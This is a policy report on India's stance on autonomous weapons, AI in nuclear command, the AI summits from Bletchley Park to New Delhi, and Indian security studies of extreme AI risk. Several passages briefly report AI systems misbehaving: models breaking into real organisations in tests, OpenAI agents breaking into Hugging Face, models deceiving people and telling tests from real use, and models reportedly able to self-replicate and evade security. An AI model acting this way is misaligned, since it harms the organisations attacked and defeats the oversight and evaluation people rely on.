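India does take part in some meetings of this kind. It co-sponsored the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, where its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". He also warned that too many parallel initiatives could produce competing sets of rules. He objected to smaller groups replacing the UN process but was content for them to add to it.

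### Why India resists a treaty

Indian officials' main argument for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that it includes the major military powers, and the rules are worth little unless those powers accept them. A treaty made elsewhere could bind dozens of countries that have no such weapons while leaving China free to build them. The 1997 landmine ban, which a group of governments wrote outside the CCW, had this problem. India, China, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined it.

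India's position on mines is a good guide to its thinking on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it again abstained on the resolution supporting the mine ban, citing the defensive value of mines for countries with long borders. But it accepts the CCW protocol on mines, which restricts how armies use them, and says it has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find. A CCW protocol that regulated autonomous weapons but left most of them legal would follow the same pattern, and is probably the strongest treaty India would accept soon.

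Officials make the security argument in general terms. Ray spoke of "differing security realities", and the ambassador used nearly the same words in September 2026, but neither named China or Pakistan. India is blunter about conventional arms. When Pakistan sponsored a resolution on regional arms control, India (2024) called preserving a regional balance of defence capabilities "both unrealistic and unacceptable", arguing that countries' security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that a resolution on the same subject passed by 180 votes to 2 in November 2026.

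The likely reason is China, because if India matched its forces to Pakistan's, it would be much weaker than its other nuclear-armed neighbour. By the same logic, any limit on autonomous weapons would be dangerous for India unless China observed it too. This is an inference from India's votes and geography. Its official statements on autonomous weapons do not make the comparison.

The third concern is that rules could make an existing lead permanent. In June 2026 Singh said that AI governance must not entrench technological divides and must give developing countries "equitable access". India has refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* also connects India's support for humanitarian law with technological independence and defence readiness.

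This is a strong objection to export controls, which would stop India from acquiring what others already have, but a poor one to a ban on particular uses. If no army may send out a machine to hunt people without supervision, the Chinese army also loses an option, probably a more advanced one. Verification is the harder problem, because a software update could remove the human on the loop from a weapon, and an inspector looking at the outside of the drone would see no difference.

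Critics think these arguments mostly serve to postpone a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as powers that have exploited the consensus rule in Geneva. The charge is consistent with India's request in 2026 for more deliberation after twelve years of talks, but less consistent with its vote for the 2025 resolution or its acceptance of the agreed elements. Campaigners add that delay lets the weapons spread. In Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complains that countries have settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

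Another reply starts from the working paper's own description of the misuse of autonomous weapons by terrorists as a grave concern. India has more reason than most countries to worry about this. Terrorist groups will ignore rules about use, so limits on making and selling the weapons would hinder them more. Such limits are hard to write if rules may not cover the "constituent technology". India's only specific proposal on this point is that the voluntary safeguards cover proliferation.

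Takshashila Institution's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025) notes that governments broadly agree that meaningful human control is important but disagree about what it means. A quick treaty might therefore include the phrase campaigners want but leave each army to interpret it.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed, in which both countries used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before. Indian officials said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May alone. India used Harops and other loitering munitions, which wait over an area before diving onto a target.

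An automated system called Akashteer combined radar data for the army's air defences, so units did not have to report by voice. The government said it performed almost perfectly, but that claim warrants some caution because the government was one side in the war and hopes to export the system. The need for such a system is easier to accept, since no operations room could track hundreds of small drones by telephone.

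Officials drew lessons mainly about how many weapons India needed and who supplied them. In July 2025 Chauhan said that India could not fight with yesterday's weapons or rely on imported technology for crucial missions. Later that month the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, announced drone platoons for infantry battalions and new artillery units with loitering munitions. In August Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, a plan for a national defensive shield by 2035. Chauhan saw dependence on foreign suppliers as the weak point, as MeitY did after the cutoff of Anthropic's models a year later.

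The fighting also gave India a stronger military reason to want autonomy, although officials rarely say so. Most drones need a radio link to an operator or a satellite signal to navigate, and both armies jammed these. A drone that can recognise its target by itself keeps working after the link fails, but it then has no human on the loop, since nobody can call it back. An army that buys drones to withstand jamming will therefore be reluctant to promise constant supervision.

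India's position in Geneva predated the war, however. The working paper came out six days after the ceasefire, but India's *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025) had already argued for limiting any instrument to lethal systems. The fighting made that limit more valuable to India, because systems that shoot down drones target machines rather than people, so India could automate them completely under its own proposal.

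### Nuclear command

A nuclear decision allows far less room for error, and in South Asia it may allow very little time. For a ballistic missile on an efficient path over a fairly short distance, a rough flight time is

t = √(2R/g),

where R is the distance and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Lahore is about 425 kilometres from Delhi, which gives 295 seconds, or just under five minutes. From 2,000 kilometres away, in western China, the answer is nearly 11 minutes. The formula ignores the curve of the Earth and the minute or so in which the engine burns, so real flights usually take a little longer, but a missile on a flatter path could arrive sooner.

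India's nuclear doctrine, published in January 2003, reduces the pressure these numbers create. Under it, India will not use nuclear weapons first and will retaliate massively if attacked with them. A country that plans to strike second can wait until the enemy's missiles have landed, as long as it makes sure that enough weapons, and someone with authority to use them, survive. India therefore has less need for a machine that makes decisions in seconds than a country that plans to launch on warning does.

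India's no-first-use policy has an exception: the doctrine retains the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. In 2019 Rajnath Singh said the policy's future "depends on the circumstances", but India reaffirmed it at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026.

The doctrine also allows only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, a group of civilian politicians chaired by the prime minister, to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Adviser chairs an Executive Council that advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. For many years India was thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, which made a hasty launch physically difficult. Missiles in sealed canisters and on submarines weaken that safeguard, because their warheads may already be fitted.

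India's commitment on AI in nuclear command is public but not legally binding. In November 2025 the First Committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. India (2025) abstained, stating that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", that the subject needed more discussion and that AI might improve nuclear command.

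India repeated the commitment in February 2026 and reportedly used firmer wording that October. Pudhari News' *India UN Nuclear Weapons* (2026), in Marathi, reports that India told the United Nations that only humans should take the final decision. The same month, India called for universal and verifiable nuclear disarmament, according to Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026). No treaty binds India to human control, and other countries have no way to check whether India maintains it.

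The commitment covers the decision to launch but little of the information behind it. The remark about improving nuclear command suggests that India wants to keep the option of using AI for early warning, intelligence or communications. This is an inference, as no official has described such a system. If software reported an incoming conventional missile as nuclear, the prime minister would still decide whether to launch, so India would have kept its commitment, but the decision would be based on the software's error. India has long warned the UN that keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert could lead to their accidental use, and software that speeds up warnings without making them more accurate would add to that danger.

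India and Pakistan have already had a serious accident in which AI had no known role. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace before crashing, and Pakistani officers had to judge what it was in that time. Restraint by people in Pakistan mattered as much as anything in Indian procedure.

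A commitment shared with its neighbours would benefit India more than one it makes alone. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have separate agreements to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, but neither mentions AI.

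## India's positions at AI summits and the United Nations

India appears to have signed none of the summit texts on military AI. It has signed at least one text at every summit on civilian AI since the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In 2023 and 2024 it agreed with other governments that frontier models could cause catastrophic or severe harm. India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, and the declaration its guests endorsed there does not mention such harm.

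### From Bletchley Park to Paris

India, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw potential in the strongest models for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and covers "unintended issues of control" as well as misuse. The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and accepted that a country might classify risks according to its "national circumstances", as India's Guidelines committee later planned to do.

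Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, spoke for India and concentrated on smaller dangers. He told the plenary that governments had let social media innovation get ahead of regulation, and that toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" had followed, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He wanted companies to answer for "user harm", and a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the rules. He was also due to join a session on the misuse of frontier models, including its consequences for biosecurity, but in IndiaAI's official account of the second day (2023), he again spoke of user harm. After the summit, Das (2023) reported his message under the headline *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*.

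Chandrasekhar's lesson from social media is a good argument for regulating early. Two years later the Guidelines committee adopted "Innovation over Restraint", which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

Six weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, India hosted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that it chaired at the time, and used the role to promote access and development. Ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) in New Delhi on 13 December. India added "collaborative AI", meaning projects that would give members fairer access to the resources needed for AI research, according to The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi Declaration on AI, its responsible use*. The declaration also made agriculture a new priority. The risks it listed included disinformation, unemployment and threats to privacy and human rights.

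The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts, and India joined only the second. The first, the leaders' declaration, came from a small group built around the G7, so India's absence from it is weak evidence of disagreement. The next day, India and 26 others joined AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Some accounts of India's record miss the ministerial statement. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, lists India among the "notable omissions" at Seoul, which is correct only for the leaders' declaration.

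The ministerial statement is the most specific text on severe risk that India has signed. The dangers it lists include models that help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could "evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", as quoted by Channels TV. The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement of its kind. India had promised to help write such thresholds, but the Indian Guidelines, published eighteen months later, contain none.

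Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The joint statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability, jobs and market concentration, and 58 countries endorsed it. The United States and Britain did not. Britain objected that the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, while the American vice president complained about excessive European regulation. In his speech, Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. His reply assumes that humans will keep control of that future, when the worry is that they could lose it.

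### New Delhi, February 2026

About 600,000 people attended the India AI Impact Summit, and more than 100 countries sent delegations. Seven working groups, which India called chakras, did the preparatory work. Each produced something that governments or companies could use voluntarily.

| Working group | Main product |
|---|---|
| AI for economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI uses that have worked |
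| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources of AI |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI |

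One of the seven groups covered safety, and it aimed for transparency, reliability and public trust. According to Singh and colleagues, it proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing AI systems in the Global South. The idea appeared in the declaration as the Trusted AI Commons.

Modi opened the summit on 19 February with what he called the M.A.N.A.V. vision, a slogan MP-IDSA has since taken up. *Manav* is Hindi for "human", and the letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) briefly explains each. Sovereignty, for example, means that data belongs to its rightful owner, and validity means that AI must be lawful and verifiable. Rules on dangerous models would most likely fall under accountability, which includes "robust oversight",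 but Modi did not say what that oversight would cover.

Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which has both destroyed and helped, and said that AI without direction would bring disruption. In the official English account, he said that command must stay "in human hands". The Hindi transcript, narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026), has *apne haath mein*, "in our own hands", which could refer to humanity or to India. He gave the example of GPS, which suggests a route while the driver decides. The comparison suits AI that gives advice, but an AI agent that books the tickets and drives the car leaves its owner fewer decisions. GPS was also an odd example for a speech about sovereignty, since the American government runs it.

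Modi's specific proposals dealt with everyday harm. He wanted labels on AI-made content, like nutrition labels on food, and AI that was safe for children. He also argued for open code, saying that millions of young people could then make AI better and safer. Openness often does improve ordinary software, because more readers find more bugs. But nobody can recall a published model that can help with a bioweapon, and users can strip out its safeguards.

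Near the end, the prime minister divided the world into people who see fear in AI (*bhay*) and people who see fortune (*bhagya*), and put India in the second group. In the Hindi version he added that the fearful "always talk that way", a remark missing from the official English account. He had an obvious reason to take this line because he was trying to attract investors, and companies announced more than 200 billion dollars of investment at the summit. But it made it hard for officials to raise severe risks without seeming fearful.

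The declaration followed the same priorities. The full text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), as published by an Indian embassy, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", but "voluntary" occurs ten times. The most concrete problem in it is AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policies, but did not name any threats, not even cyberattacks.

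One sentence in the 2026 text seems to be based on the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters worked from the older text, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

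The signatures are the summit's strongest result. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Singh and colleagues counted at least 92 in April. The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Pakistan, South Africa and Nigeria are not on the embassy's list, although Nigeria had signed at both Bletchley Park and Seoul.

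Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Sarvam, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* also lists Google, Microsoft and three more Indian developers as signatories. The signatories promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to test the models better in neglected languages and cultures.

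At Seoul, 16 companies had promised much more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The New Delhi commitments left these promises in place, and testing in more languages could expose safeguards that work only in English. But the companies in New Delhi presented that testing as a way to make models more reliable and accessible, and they made no new promises about dangerous capabilities.

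### Vaishnaw's foreword and the report behind it

The same month, Vaishnaw went further than the declaration in one of the forewords to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. He called safety and security "critical priorities". He drew attention to dangerous capability thresholds and to "if-then" commitments, under which a developer must add certain safeguards if its model turns out to have a certain ability. He admitted that the world's frameworks for managing risk were "still immature".

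He then said that for India and the Global South, AI safety was "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He said fair access to computing power and data, responsible openness and international cooperation were essential.

The connection between access and safety is partly sound. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government without computing power or trained testers has to rely on a foreign company's assurance that a model is safe, so "institutional readiness" is a real safety problem. But access does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen threatens Indians whether or not it works well in Tamil, and wider access gives more people the chance to misuse it.

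The report's main findings concern dangers of this second kind. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. Safety tests had also become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the report's scope since the year before, leaving out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright to concentrate on frontier risks. India, meanwhile, was shifting the summit's focus away from those risks.

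The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Indian Guidelines lean towards waiting. In contrast, the companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so before anyone had used their models to make a weapon. Vaishnaw mentioned "significant evidence gaps" and wanted them closed "alongside innovation", which leaves open what a government should do in the meantime.

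### The United Nations and the call for red lines

India has supported work on civilian AI at the UN, where every country has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who report each year on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together for discussion, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and their mandate excludes military AI.

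The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, with the United States voting against. One member is Balaraman Ravindran, the chairman of the Guidelines committee. His membership doesn't commit the Indian government to anything, but it means the panel includes an Indian scientist who takes loss of control seriously.

The UN route suits India for the reason Chandrasekhar gave in 2023, that many countries should decide how to govern AI, rather than one or two. India has said much less about which dangers those countries should address.

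In September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. The Indian government does not appear to have endorsed the call. It could easily have accepted the part about nuclear weapons, since it told the UN that autumn that humans would take any decision to use them. The New Delhi summit, held between the call and its deadline, was an obvious place to begin, but its declaration contains no red lines.

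### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. India was hosting a summit at the time for BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The leaders' declaration called for access, safety, security and cooperation on AI, but not for any restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

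In the column *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) considered this a wasted opportunity and urged India to support a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, and governments would agree on capability thresholds that triggered more tests or a halt. MK rejected basing policy on one researcher's forecast of extinction and relied instead on incidents that had already happened. For instance, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models broke into real organisations. MK also insisted that a pause must not help American and Chinese companies preserve their lead, which is the concern most likely to matter in Delhi.

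According to Business Standard, IT ministry sources responded on 21 September that India had no reason to pause because it was not at the frontier. They added that India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models and that the ministry was "of course" concerned about safety. Amodei and the others needed governments outside the race to give political support to slowing the companies inside it, but had not asked India to stop its own work, such as building speech models for farmers. The sources took no position on supporting a slowdown. The Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that it would help China. By keeping quiet, India avoided a quarrel with Washington while it wanted access to American models.

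Much of the commentary accepted the ministry's framing. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) argued that India still had computing capacity, models and safeguards to build while others debated a slowdown. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought wider adoption and its consequences were the more immediate concern for India. India still has an interest in how fast frontier AI advances, since its banks were already rushing to patch software because of one American model, though the analysts may be right about what Indian ministries should spend most of their time on. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) was more ambitious, arguing that Indian legislation could set an example for other emerging economies.

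By October, Vaishnaw was saying that the time had come to regulate AI within India. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that he also stressed training and ensuring that AI left no section of society behind. Later that month he asked for shared principles among the three or four leading AI countries, which is the closest thing to a diplomatic response. This would leave the work to very few countries, an arrangement Chandrasekhar had warned against at Bletchley Park.

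### A wider agenda or a weaker one

Singh and colleagues consider this history a success. In their view, India turned a conversation among the makers of frontier models into one about what AI does for everyone else, and won broader agreement than any earlier host. Carnegie India helped one of the seven working groups and contributed to the Impact Commons, so some of their praise is for its own work, but the numbers do support their view.

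| Summit | Countries that joined the text India signed | Gravest danger in that text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | Disruption of jobs, markets and the environment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 by 24 February | Strain on energy and natural resources |

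Three African countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and twelve are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western governments and companies dominate the rules for AI and often sideline the priorities of poorer countries. That criticism would have been hard to answer if the summits had stayed limited to a couple of dozen governments.

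India also did not start the shift away from safety at the summits. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. In New Delhi, the American delegation strongly rejected any mechanism for governing AI globally. India had to write a text that the United States would sign. The United States had not signed the Paris statement, and it might have refused a stronger text in New Delhi.

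Critics argue that India obtained the signatures by removing the substance. MK makes this complaint about BRICS, where safety was one of several desirable outcomes listed. It applies more strongly to the February declaration, where safety was not listed.

The comparison with Seoul supports the critics. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, Chile and Mexico all signed the ministers' statement there, which covered chemical weapons and models that deceive their overseers, so addressing the Global South's concerns did not require dropping severe risk. The Bletchley declaration had covered both catastrophe and the digital divide in about three pages, and New Delhi could have kept a paragraph on catastrophe while expanding the material on the divide. The governments most likely to object were the United States, given its position in 2026, and perhaps China, which had not signed the Seoul ministers'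 statement. The wish to have both great powers sign therefore explains the omission better than the needs of poorer countries do.

It is not known who removed the word "safety". The host normally prepares the draft, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that India did not push to include the word. They see the emphasis on security as a broadening of the earlier agenda, but that reading is generous because the relevant paragraph names no security threat.

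India broadened the summits and let their original subject drop, though it could have kept that subject on the wider agenda. The immediate loss was small, because the Bletchley and Seoul texts were also voluntary and governments had done little about the thresholds they promised. The loss became more noticeable in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The latest declaration that the United States, China and India had all signed contained no language on loss of control, and the last one that did was the Bletchley declaration.

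## Security institutes on AGI

India's diplomats let severe risks drop out of the summit texts, but some retired security officials and strategists wanted the government to take those risks more seriously. On 15 January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit, Alok Joshi, chairman of the National Security Advisory Board, launched the study of extreme AI risk by Waslekar and colleagues. *India's AI Gambit* (2026), an account of the launch by Strategic Foresight Group, the institute that wrote the study, lists members of Joshi's board, people from the armed forces and staff of the Principal Scientific Adviser among those present. The institute thought this was probably the first time senior Indian policymakers had met to discuss what increasingly autonomous AI could mean for national security.

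The institute was praising its own event, but Pankaj Saran, who gave the opening address, had made a similar point before. In July 2025 he told an online panel that the operational ministries were driving AI policy and that "we are not hearing very much from the security people", according to *India's AI Gambit*, a summary by Founding Fuel, the business publication that co-hosted the panel. He added that the security side was working on the subject out of public view.

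### Pathogens, runaway AI and rules made elsewhere

Waslekar and colleagues write most about terrorism, the threat that Indian security officials know best. Groups that attack India have usually had to smuggle people and weapons across a border. Waslekar and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need by helping extremists create a pathogen with far less money and expertise than it used to take. An outbreak in Kashmir, the Northeast or Delhi could spread fast because India has crowded cities, weak rural health services and porous borders.

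The point about borders is too strong. A model can supply a design or instructions, but someone still has to buy materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and the police could notice at each step. Contagion is a better reason to worry, since infected travellers would carry the disease across guarded borders. They would also carry it into Pakistan, and that risk might deter a group whose leaders live there, though not one that wants mass death for its own sake.

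Sundeep Waslekar's 2025 essay *India's AI Gambit*, which has the same title as the later study, cited an experiment in which AI generated 40,000 toxic compounds in six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers used drug-discovery software and physically made none of the compounds. Their result shows that it is easy to find a poison on a computer, which was never the hardest part of building a chemical weapon. The safeguards against biological misuse that several developers added to their models in 2025 are better evidence for the study's concern.

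Waslekar and colleagues base their concern about loss of control on the size of the possible harm. They quote a business leader who said that even a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 would justify preparing for it. They believe India could do nothing about a runaway system once it existed, so "prevention is the only cure". Some Indian commentators reply that people have always learned to manage dangerous technologies, from fire to nuclear energy. Waslekar and colleagues respond by citing wildfires that rich countries fail to contain, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the Covid-19 pandemic.

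Those cases show that people often lose control of things they thought they had mastered. But people recovered from all of them, so they are better arguments for emergency planning than for prevention alone. An early runaway agent might depend on rented computers and stolen passwords, and a government that had rehearsed could cut off both. The study's call for scenario exercises makes sense only if India could act in such an emergency.

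The remaining argument is about who writes the rules. At the July 2025 panel, Waslekar said that India was refusing to acknowledge the risk of AGI and that the same thing had happened with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India took part in the treaty negotiations in the 1960s and objected, unsuccessfully, that the treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers. That history suggests that India needs leverage as well as a place in negotiations.

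Waslekar and colleagues count 900 million Indian customers and think foreign developers' desire for access to them gives India leverage. One of their examples is the licensing rule for imported laptops that India announced in 2023. They write that Apple, Dell and Lenovo then sped up local assembly. They leave out that the government postponed the rule within a day and later replaced it with a much lighter system of import authorisations, after complaints from industry and Washington. The case shows that India can put pressure on foreign technology companies, but also that it may quickly give way.

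Waslekar's account of American chip controls is even weaker. He told the panel that the United States restricted chip exports to India because India did not discuss frontier risk, whereas the Emirati company G42 had published a safety framework. But the Biden administration's January 2025 rule put the United Arab Emirates in the same middle group as India, and the Trump administration had abandoned the rule two months before the panel met.

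### Three tiers of risk

The study proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers but leaves the final categories to the National Security Council. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unacceptable | Systems capable of large-scale cyber manipulation, of helping users make chemical or biological weapons, of deception, self-replication and escape from human control, or of large-scale manipulation | A model that guides a novice through growing a pathogen |
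| Systemic | Systems that violate constitutional principles on bias and equity, can undermine infrastructure, or are aimed at violating human rights | Welfare software that rejects applicants from one caste |
| Operational | Deepfakes, fraud, crime and other risks that ministries have already identified | A cloned voice in a telephone scam |

The executive summary calls the top tier "existential", which describes the size of a harm, while "totally unacceptable" describes how the law should treat it. A model that can break into bank networks might deserve a ban without threatening humanity's existence. At the launch, Waslekar gave yet another list of four, leaving out large-scale manipulation and adding models that could disrupt nuclear weapons.

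A harder problem is that the word "capable" makes the top tier too broad. Claude Mythos would probably have fallen into it, because it can find and exploit flaws in major software. Several frontier models have deceived people in tests, which could put them there too. Three months after the study appeared, MeitY was asking Washington for access to Mythos to protect Indian systems. A literal ban on everything in the top tier would deprive Indian defenders of the strongest tools without taking them from attackers. A workable rule would have to consider a model's safeguards and users as well as its abilities, so that CERT-In could use a hacking model that the public could not.

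The tiers may also conflict with the study's support for Indian scientific AI. Its best example is Fathom-R1-14B, a mathematical reasoning model that the Mumbai company Fractal adapted, reportedly for about $499, from a smaller model in the family of China's DeepSeek R1. According to Founding Fuel's summary, Waslekar's panel heard that DeepSeek R1 could replicate itself and get past cybersecurity. If so, the top tier would exclude R1. The smaller model behind Fathom may well lack those abilities, but someone would have to test it, and the study does not specify a test or a passing score.

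### What the study wants the state to do

Most of the security proposals concern the National Security Council, which would get an AI Security and Foresight Unit to watch for extreme threats and would run exercises on AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and "autonomous escalation". The government would also write standard procedures for cases where someone might be using AI to develop a weapon. A National AI Council under the prime minister would bring together the security council, MeitY, the defence and space research organisations and private scientists. Parliament would debate AI before the ministries settled policy.

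These proposals address a gap. MeitY knows how to run digital services but is badly placed to judge whether a terrorist group could use a model to make a pathogen. An exercise could show, for instance, that the health ministry detects an outbreak quickly but does not know whom to call about a suspicious AI account.

Some of the study's legal proposals rely on documents that India has not enacted or published. The study asks the government to amend the Digital India Act, yet it acknowledges elsewhere that nobody had introduced such a bill in Parliament by December 2025. It also proposes adding AI risk to India's National Security Doctrine, but India has not published a comprehensive one. Business Standard's *The case for a national security law* (2026) was still reporting calls for a formal strategy that November.

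Every model developed in India or imported would need a national security impact report. That would mean far too many reports, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. Most are small variations on others, and a tool that sorts photographs of fruit does not need the National Security Council's attention. Limiting the requirement to the strongest few dozen models would make it manageable, but an official without access to the model or staff to test it could still do little more than summarise the developer's own safety report.

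"Strict entry barriers" would keep out models that posed even a distant risk of escaping control or manipulating people on a large scale. India could enforce this against a company that sells a chatbot by blocking the service or its payments, but it could do little about a model that anyone can download. Saran's foreword is more cautious than the recommendations. He suggested that impact reports "may not be out of place" and that the National Security Council Secretariat should study the subject, but he did not endorse a ban on dangerous models.

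### A cap on computing power

Waslekar's 2025 essay, which NatStrat and Founding Fuel published together, went beyond national rules. He wanted India to persuade other countries of the Global South to propose an "AI of Humanity Agreement". The agreement would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, create an international laboratory for AI in science and health, and set up training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. The laboratory would be modelled on ITER, the multinational fusion project in France.

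The limit would be 10^28 arithmetic operations for training one model. It would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. Waslekar put it at 100,000 times what Indian language models used at the time, so a typical Indian model would have needed

10^28 ÷ 10^5 = 10^23 operations.

Indian developers have since become more ambitious, but the cap would still be 400 times the most computation that Sarvam could do in six months on its subsidised chips.

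Leading developers rarely publish how much computing their models took, so comparing the cap with the frontier models of 2026 requires some guesswork. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a twentieth of the cap. The computing used for the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models of mid-2026 would have needed roughly 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and developers would reach the cap between May and September 2027.

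The study gives chip counts for three countries in late 2025. If each country could run all its chips as one cluster at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, a training run at the cap would take this long:

| Country | Chips | Time for 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|
| India | 38,000 | 21 years |
| China | 110,000 | 7 years |
| United States | 850,000 | 340 days |

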